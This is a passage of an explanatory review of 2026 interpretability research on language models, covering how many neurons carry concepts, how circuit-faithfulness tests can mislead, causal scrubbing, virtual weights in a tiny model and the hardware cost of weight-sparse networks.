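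Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented single steps, such as the one from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

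*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) bears more directly on whether researchers need a second network. It reports that the strongest neuron activations explain most of a model's computation and are about as interpretable as the activations of transcoder latents. Many latents were copies of single neurons, in that they read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as a neuron and were active when it was. The latents that didn't match a neuron varied with the random seed used to train the transcoder.

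Some of what transcoders seemed to have discovered was already in the neurons. But the transcoders' other latents represented many more interpretable concepts that the neurons' own output directions did not. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports the claim that neurons are readable, but it also gives reason to think that a list of neurons leaves out some concepts.

None of this work measured the 90% figure itself. The forum user inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, announced a study that will test it by labelling neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether the results extend to the leading companies' closed models, but thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer.

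### The objections of Potts and Hilton

The best-known criticisms came within days of the essay, in interviews and posts reported by *MIT Technology Review*. Newsroom America summarised that article in *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026). Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and objected that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

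Potts was responding to an essay whose language-model figures came from preliminary audits. Three weeks later, Tigges and colleagues published measurements for one model, which at least partly address his objection that the view was a hunch. They don't address his other objection, that even if each neuron is readable, a researcher explaining why a model gave a particular answer still has to find out which neurons mattered and how they worked together.

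Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are far apart but compatible, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts poles that have a recognisable main job. Hilton estimates how much of the model's workings people understand, and a list of parts with their jobs is only a small portion of that. Knowing that one neuron detects French and another detects quotation marks doesn't explain what the model does with a French quotation. The list would also have gaps in important places. In a circuit of a hundred neurons, like the one for verb agreement, about ten would lack a single main job if the neurons resemble the poles in the audit.

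Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it isn't a significant update to the big picture, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) presents him as disputing the claim, but his reported comments are milder than that.

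In the same report, Cammarata conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that some people had taken his claims too far and that his findings are not a full solution. He said it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

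## How many neurons and layers it takes to carry one concept

On the superposition view, a network packs its concepts into overlapping directions, so a researcher should have to examine many neurons to follow one concept, and more neurons than sparse-autoencoder latents. A few neurons should be enough if, as on the readable-neuron view, most neurons have one main function. The counts that several groups published in 2026 range from six neurons to 286,000, largely because the groups counted different things.

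### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues counted the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should continue with "have" rather than "has". Their measure, m, is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on m, kept the top few as the circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

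faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

where the brackets show which neurons work normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the neurons should achieve nothing without it. Suppose the correct form leads by 4 points in the full model and by 0 when every neuron is fixed. If the lead is 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0.2 without it, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

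About 200 neurons brought both measures close to perfect. The model has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so the circuit is about 0.04% of them. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions twice. But the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism, because the test leaves the attention layers working, and these have to carry information about the subject to the verb's position.

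Two changes made the circuits this small. One was to read an MLP layer's activations before the multiplication by W_out, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier studies had usually taken the coordinates of the layer's output, after that multiplication, as their "neurons". Those are coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no particular reason to expect any one of them to mean anything. If one neuron fires and its output vector has 4,096 nonzero entries, describing the event takes one number before the multiplication and 4,096 afterwards.

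The other change was a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, compares two inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". It moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one input to its value on the other, measures how steeply m changes at each step, and multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. The slopes are noisy in deep networks, and each step requires a backward pass.

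Arora and colleagues replaced this with RelP (relevance patching), which takes one backward pass. RelP treats the network as linear around the current input by freezing the attention pattern, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function. Gated neurons multiply two numbers, a and b. An ordinary gradient calculation credits the whole product to each number, for a total of 2ab, so RelP halves both credits to make them add up to ab. These approximations affect only the choice of neurons, since the final test ablates neurons in the original model.

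With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder latents. With RelP, the two were about the same size, so training a sparse autoencoder did not produce a smaller circuit for subject-verb agreement, at least with the publicly available autoencoders used in the comparison.

Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing a string, in a weight-sparse model, had nine connections. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a circuit in a dense network can have few neurons and still have too many connections for anyone to follow one by one.

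A question with an intermediate step shows more clearly how a concept is spread over layers. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons each passed a threshold of 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The two "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the two "Texas" neurons in layers 6 and 21, and the three that favour "Austin" in layers 30 and 31.

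Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state, but other neurons may also represent Texas. The other 234 neurons also passed the threshold, and a lower threshold would have included more. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups that recur across millions of prompts

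Arora and colleagues chose a task and then looked for its neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons first and then worked out what each group did. They estimated which neurons mattered most to Llama-3.1-8B's prediction on each of ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance, and divided them into groups with a clustering algorithm.

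One group of six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, makes the model more likely to follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six changed predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. The researchers then removed about 86,000 other neurons in those six layers, keeping only these six neurons and four "always on" neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts. This changed predictions by a median divergence of 0.053.

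Shilov and colleagues describe the six neurons as a redundant vote. Removing any one of them barely damages the model's performance, but removing several damages it more. For example, if each neuron adds 1 to the lead of words that start with a vowel, and a lead of 3 settles the choice, the model can lose any three of the six.

Other groups vary in size and in how many layers they cover.

| Behaviour | Neurons | Layers |
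|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an" | 6 | 6 |
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 |
| Copying a name from earlier in the text | 7 | 4 |
| Closing a parenthesis | 32 | 8 |
| Addition | 8 | 2 |
| Multiplication | 42 | 4 |

Choosing between "is" and "are" takes nine neurons in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, compared with about 200 in Arora and colleagues'. Shilov and colleagues used simpler sentences, but the tests also differ. Arora and colleagues fixed every neuron outside the circuit, so their circuits had to include all the neurons that contribute to recognising the subject. Shilov and colleagues intervened only at the last token and only in the layers they were testing, so everything the model had computed at earlier tokens, and all the neurons in the remaining layers, could still contribute without being counted among the nine.

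The six neurons for "an" show how compact a behaviour can be, but the search found no such group for most predictions, so they are a poor guide to the typical behaviour. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, and the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. They suggest that some of the other predictions may need many neurons, and that their method may have missed the groups responsible for others.

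### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Another kind of test uses ordinary text instead of selected behaviours. For each token, a program keeps the neurons with the largest activations in every layer and sets the others to zero. It then measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

The 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues reported for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comes from this test. In that model, a router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer, of which they kept the strongest 320, or 7.8%. With a 2.9% rise, a starting loss of 2.00 would become 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

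Such an average may hide a larger decline on particular tasks, a limitation that *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) acknowledges in its own measurements. The paper also notes that counts of this kind are upper bounds, because a better ranking of neurons might yield a smaller set that works equally well. For instance, a neuron with a moderate activation and a long output vector can add more to the residual stream than one with a stronger activation and a short output vector.

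Some neurons also matter more than others for predicting text in general. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons in the small model Pythia-160M with similar ones in GPT-2, which had been trained separately. Removing the 2,672 matched neurons, 7% of the total, made Pythia's predictions sharply worse. Removing equal numbers of other neurons from the same layers did less damage.

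### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' figures for this test all come from one model. In the study of 23 open models that preceded the promised test of Cammarata's 90% figure, inneratom-ai set the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons:

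smallest: 0.379 × 36,900 ≈ 14,000 neurons per token

largest: 0.215 × 1,330,000 ≈ 286,000 neurons per token

The number of neurons therefore rose about twentyfold. It would have stayed at 14,000 only if the share had fallen to about 1%. Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The average number per layer also rose sixfold, from about 780 to 4,600.

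| Family | Model sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, larger models kept more neurons, but the number grew more slowly than model size. Other factors matter too, because the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needed more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Some of the growth may also come from how the test sets its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute increase. The limit is 0.058 for a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3.0. Repeating the test with the same absolute rise for every model would show how much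 this matters.

These totals also include everything the model does on a token, from grammar and spelling to the topic of the document. If 286,000 neurons represent 1,000 concepts that share no neurons, each concept has 286 neurons on average. With 10,000 concepts, the average falls to about 29. The test can't show whether the larger models spread each concept more widely or use more concepts at once.

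### The shared expert and the router

The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%. That fits a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is about 18%.

But the model needs only part of the shared expert. When inneratom-ai ranked the neurons of the shared and chosen experts together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same limit. This is the fairest figure to compare with the dense models, and is still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

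The router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, a neuron there that responds to every input will look like a number detector. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped by k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of by the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping.

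This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Its choice of expert depends much less on the token it is processing, and inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the check on that model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that studies also disagree about whether routers in general sort text by subject area or by token identity.

### Reading what a neuron adds

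Shone and Dunlap examined whether each neuron contributes a recognisable concept, which counting neurons can't show. They translated the neurons' output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from the residual stream by the model's final matrix, W_U, to see which tokens it favours. This works fairly well near the end of the model. In earlier layers it often produces gibberish, because the layers still to come would have transformed the vector first. The J-lens adds an estimate of their effect:

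J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The derivative is a matrix describing how a small change there alters the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer. "Norm" rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a list of the words that a vector tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

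*J-Space* (2026) gives an example from a 34-layer Gemma model reading "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "Spiders" is the top word in layers 22 to 24, although it isn't in the prompt and doesn't need to come next. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. On a similar prompt in Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6, which is evidence that such words matter to the computation.

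The lens can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and anything the model represents but is unlikely to put into words. It is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version that discards groups of activations whose gradients distort the average.

The lens is convenient to apply to neurons because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so one reading covers every input, apart from the sign. The sign matters for the neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds the reverse of its output vector, and the lens should be applied to that reversed vector. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

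### Two concepts at once, and one meaning across layers

In the example of cats, cars and pianos, suppose neuron A served both cats and cars by writing a mixture of "cat" and "car". It would write both whenever it fired, because its vector can't change, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once only 1% of the time, which suggests that language models seldom work this way.

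The 1% figure is weaker evidence about concepts that the lens reads poorly. These include the compound words that Gurnee and colleagues traced to combinations of shared neurons, because the words consist of several tokens and the neurons are in early layers. The figure is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single job. The audit of neuron jobs described earlier, by contrast, covered what each neuron does across all its strong activations.

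Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is plausible because a vector added to the residual stream at layer 10 is still part of the running total at layer 20, unless something in between has cancelled it. It is therefore useful for later layers to read it in the same way. The roughly constant meaning also makes counting simpler, because a researcher can recognise that neurons in layers 12 and 25 contribute to the same concept without needing a separate dictionary for each layer.

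Different layers use only approximately the same coordinates. If they all matched the final layer's exactly, the logit lens would work at every layer and the J-lens would be unnecessary.

### How facts are spread

Each fact in a dense network usually depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons mostly represent related concepts and that the model recalls a fact through several readable paths, so dependence on many neurons doesn't necessarily mean that the network is tangled.

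Suppose "Austin" leads the next most likely answer by 6 points, and 30 neurons each contribute 0.2 of that lead. Some might respond to Texas, some to capital cities and some to the word "Austin". Removing any one leaves a lead of 5.8, and the lead disappears only when all 30 are removed. The fact is spread across 30 neurons, but each can still have a short description. By contrast, Olah's code for coloured shapes uses only four neurons, but none of them can be interpreted without the others.

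The number of neurons that carry a fact is a poor measure of how hard the fact is to read, because thirty readable neurons can be easier to understand than four unreadable ones. The weak point in the evidence is the word "related". Almost any neuron concerned with places has some connection to Austin, so a loose standard would make most facts look readable. A useful control would show judges the neurons for two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of Texas and Ohio, and test whether they could tell which neurons belonged to which fact.

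### Why sparse doesn't mean few

The counts answer separate questions, and only some of them concern a single concept.

| Study | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | about 200 neurons | Neurons needed to choose the right verb form with all other neurons fixed |
| Shilov and colleagues | 6 neurons for "an" | Neurons needed within six layers, with the other layers intact |
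| inneratom-ai | 14,000 to 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 | Neurons needed for everything the model does on one token |
| Shone and Dunlap | about 1% of cases or fewer | How often one neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once |

A sparse set of neurons is a small share of the network, but it can still contain many neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model uses a smaller share of its neurons on each token than the smallest does, yet it uses twenty times as many neurons. At ten seconds per description, a person would need nearly 800 hours to read about all 286,000 neurons it uses on one token, and the model would use a different set for the next token. The readable-neuron view is strongest for narrow behaviours such as choosing "have" or "has", where the neurons involved are both sparse and fairly few.

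Sparse activity is also compatible with the superposition view. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features shared dimensions only when they were rare, so a network that packs many concepts into its neurons should also have few concepts active at a time. The size of the circuits is better evidence for choosing between the two views. The superposition view gave researchers reason to expect that a circuit would need many more neurons than learned features, but this was not the case for subject-verb agreement.

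## Whether a small circuit shows what the model really computes

A small circuit is evidence about how a model works only if the full model does the task the same way. To check this, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the network still gives the right answers. But this tests an altered network, and researchers often use a program that selects what to ablate based on whether the answers stay right.

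### How a wrong circuit can score well

Suppose the correct token leads by 4 points because fourteen nodes each add 1 to its lead and ten each subtract 1. A pruning program could keep four of the fourteen and remove the other twenty nodes, whose effects cancel. The lead would still be 4. If only the twenty removed nodes were working, the lead would be 0. By the measures that Arora and colleagues use for neuron circuits, this circuit would have a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0, yet it leaves out twenty of the twenty-four nodes that determine the model's answer.

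A search has many chances to find such a combination, because there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from a network of 1,000.

Normalisation can also make a wrong circuit look right. At several points, including just before it computes the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by its typical size. Suppose fifty nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, for a total of 5, and the stream's typical size is 10. After normalisation, the signal is 0.5. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes adds only 0.5 in total, but if pruning also shrinks the stream's typical size to 1, the signal after normalisation is still 0.5.

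After choosing the nodes, the pruning program of Gao and colleagues also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores to suit the task. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### The replication in small story models

Drori replicated the weight-sparse work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, using one dense and three sparse models with two layers each. As in the original, the sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with the full models and found four reasons to distrust the circuits.

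Pruning could find a circuit even for a nonsense task. In the ordinary pronoun task, the correct continuation of "when leo ran to the beach," is "he". Drori changed the correct continuation to "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The model had no reason to learn this task, so the search had presumably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things. The real task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, which Drori found somewhat reassuring. The same comparison could serve as a control in other studies, since a circuit is better evidence of what the model computes if it is much smaller than the circuit for a nonsense version of the task.

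A circuit for the real pronoun task left out an important step. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but pruning removed all of that head's queries and keys, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes are very active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. With eight tokens, the head outputs about an eighth of the name's value, which is weak but still indicates the gender. According to Drori, this mechanism was not available to the original model, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model finds the name.

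Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. In a circuit that chooses between "him" and "her", one node was positive at the last token if the first name was female, and lowered the score of "him". In the full model, the node's activation at that token didn't depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Researchers can catch such changes by recording the same nodes in the full model, as Gao and colleagues did for the string-closing circuit.

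The remaining problem appeared on prompts slightly different from those used for pruning. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and pruned only on examples in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can choose the right pronoun for these by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. If both people are male, the first method gives "him" but the second method gives "her".

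The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender prompts and 89% on opposite-gender prompts. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. The full model may contain both rules, so these circuits may reflect something it really computes, but they miss whatever produces its correct answers on those prompts. All the runs used the same tuned settings, and Drori cautions that they are less independent than they could be.

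Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. Work by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim supports this distinction. They described individual weights in one of Drori's sparse models without pruning it for a task, and found simple roles for more of them than in the matching dense model.

In the replication, Drori set ablated nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages, so the original circuits may be more faithful. The original bracket circuit also passed a demanding test by correctly predicting mistakes that the unpruned model makes.

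### Different circuits with the same score

Circuits in ordinary dense models can mislead in similar ways. A faithful circuit should make the same errors as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a manually identified circuit with a faithfulness of 0.956 that reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. This gap doesn't show in the average score when most of the model's answers are correct. Not every circuit has this gap. One for completing docstrings reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

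A circuit can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. On an agreement task in *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the median accuracy was 77.7% for the circuits and 76.4% for the original model. Ablation can raise accuracy by removing pathways that favour the wrong answer, but anyone who wants to predict the model's mistakes needs to know about those pathways.

Two quite different circuits may also score equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures their overlap as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 would have an overlap of 20/180, or 11%.

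Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B. Its output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting just one of the nodes to zero doesn't change the output, so the other looks like the complete circuit on its own. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them, because both have one node.

A different intervention can separate the candidate circuits. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B outputs 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A, leaving the correct circuit, which contains both. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

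A circuit built from learned features can also match a model's behaviour without showing how the model produces it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a toy model whose mechanism researchers already knew, and found that these transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single-step computations.

### What each remedy rules out

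How well a circuit seems to explain a model's behaviour can depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the gap between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests under a soft form of ablation. Under a hard form, which isolated the circuit from the surrounding computation, the model leaned towards complying, a reversal that would have been hidden by a score that can't go below zero.

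| Remedy | What changes outside the circuit | Error it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean instead of zero ablation | Nodes keep their average value | Results that come from removing a constant the model relies on |
| Frozen normalisation | The full model's scale factors stay in place | Weak signals that pruning amplifies |
| Causal scrubbing | Nodes take values from other inputs | Wrong claims about what a node represents |
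| Random ablation | A random selection of nodes stays on | Many accidental cancellations |
| Adversarial ablation | The most damaging selection stays on | Cancellations that random choices miss |

If a node's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never normally receive, while setting it to its average, about 5, removes only the variation. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but now thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 extra nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on Drori's post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, so the effect on size seems to depend on the set-up.

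Gao and colleagues acknowledge that averages can also produce unnatural combinations of activations. They argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Their argument is reasonable for ablations chosen at random, but a pruning program searches for the ones that help performance.

Drori froze normalisation by running the full model first, saving the numbers by which it divides the residual stream, and using them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests that amplification had been making them look smaller. Freezing also improved the results on same-gender prompts for the larger of two sparse models, but worsened them for the smaller one. Drori found this surprising and suggested that unlucky settings might be the cause. Freezing normalisation does nothing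 to prevent cancellation.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the explanation as well as the choice of nodes. Researchers first state what each node represents. A program then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this shouldn't matter. For example, if a channel represents only whether a string opened with a double or single quotation mark, its value on one double-quoted string should work equally well on another. Nodes that the explanation treats as irrelevant take their values from random inputs. The program makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

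Redwood Research applied the method to induction, in which a model that has already seen "A" followed by "B" predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A revised explanation, which added comparisons of three consecutive tokens and several other pathways, recovered 86%.

A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. The method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and it may overrate an explanation that ignores parts of the model that suppress the behaviour. It is also a hard test to pass. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by its standards, and that even giving the irrelevant nodes random values was much harder than using averages. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later suggested that few people had built on it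 partly because it makes explanations look bad, and said that the explanations really are unimpressive.

Random and adversarial ablation, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for weight decomposition, address cancellation. In the 24-node example, if random ablation gives each of the 20 nodes outside the circuit an even chance of staying on, the wrong token wins in only about 2% of trials. Adversarial ablation would keep the ten nodes that subtract 1 and remove the ten that add 1, which changes the correct token's lead from 4 to −6.

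Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on weight decomposition, recommended testing circuits of nodes with an adversary in this way. The commenter suspected that recent work on neuron circuits has the same problem as pruning, but had not checked. Arora and colleagues' test can't rule out this problem, because it fixes everything outside the circuit at once. The risk should be lower, though, because they rank neurons by estimated effect instead of searching for the set with the lowest loss.

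### Reading the connections directly

Researchers could also try to read a model's connections without first pruning it for a task. Nicholas Turner and Jeffrey Wu, who supervised Drori's replication, and Joshua Batson examined this approach in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a note from Anthropic. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, kept the transcoder's error as a separate term, and calculated the direct connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

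These connections are called virtual weights, because the model doesn't store them individually. The simplest are dot products of the direction one part writes to and the direction another reads from, like the connections between transcoder latents. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, but they all pass through a stream of 256 dimensions. Many of the directions therefore overlap, and some virtual weights are interference, meaning they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

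For example, when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token after "IN" should be "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to a possible next token is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The connection runs directly from a token to an output, so a faulty transcoder can't explain the misleading weight.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to an output token, the formula is

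effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the source and p is the probability of the output token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000125. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08, about 6,400 times as much. A large weight can therefore matter very little if other parts of the model make its target token implausible.

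Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so size alone was not a reliable guide. Sometimes the largest weights were very helpful, such as those from a latent for Chinese text, which favoured pieces of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness.

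Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss, initially 3.38, by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But 30% of the virtual weights is still about 99 million, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, close to the original model's parameter count, performance was much worse.

Better measurements of individual weights may not help much. Nearly half of a random sample of weights had a positive average helpfulness, although many of the effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about eight million weights in a one-layer model. They think using a different set of features is more likely to make the connections sparse than filtering the connections better. The result supports the superposition view's claim that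 interference affects trained models, but also shows that removing interference isn't enough to make even a tiny model easy to read.

### The same methods on untrained networks

Several interpretability methods can "explain" even untrained networks, as the comparison with the dead salmon illustrated. To guard against this, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculating

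p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Linear probes on every layer of the language model BERT could distinguish positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. In a third experiment, which tested whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, the final layers clearly beat the randomised copies, so comparing against randomised copies doesn't reject every finding.

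Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so a good score on a random network doesn't mean that the trained network lacks this information. The test measures what training the later layers has added.

A similar objection applies to using random networks as evidence against circuits. Earlier studies had found that pruning networks with random weights could make them perform well on vision tasks. One commenter on Drori's post compared this to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, which wouldn't prove that the shape of a real screw reveals nothing about its purpose. The analogy is fair, but a researcher who has only the result of the search still needs a way to tell whether the circuit came from training or from the search.

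*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) used statistical tests to check whether each of six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contained unnecessary parts. Méloux and colleagues consider this the closest existing version of the practice they recommend. Many of the controls they propose take little compute, but pruning requires a new search for each randomised network. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task, so repeating the procedure on 20 randomised copies would take 5,120 jobs. Using a nonsense task like Drori's on the original model would take only 256.

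## What a readable network costs to train and run

A weight-sparse network costs far more to train and run than a dense network of equal ability, and checking its circuits carefully adds to that cost. Gao and colleagues, who developed the method, think they are unlikely ever to use it to train a leading model from scratch. Much of the cost of training and running a weight-sparse network comes from the way chips work.

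### Why chips favour dense layers

A graphics processor can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory. Dense layers suit it because every weight applies to every token. The chip copies a block of weights into a small, fast memory and uses each weight for many tokens before fetching the next block. Special circuits called Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks at once. According to Gao and colleagues, the Tensor Cores on Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for its other circuits.

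A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix in which one weight in 1,000 is nonzero has about 16,800 nonzero weights, or about four per neuron. Ordinary dense code multiplies by the zeros as well, so it does about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the layer needs. Skipping empty blocks doesn't help, because there are hardly any. If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a 128 × 256 block has about 33 of them on average, and the chance that it has none is less than one in a trillion.

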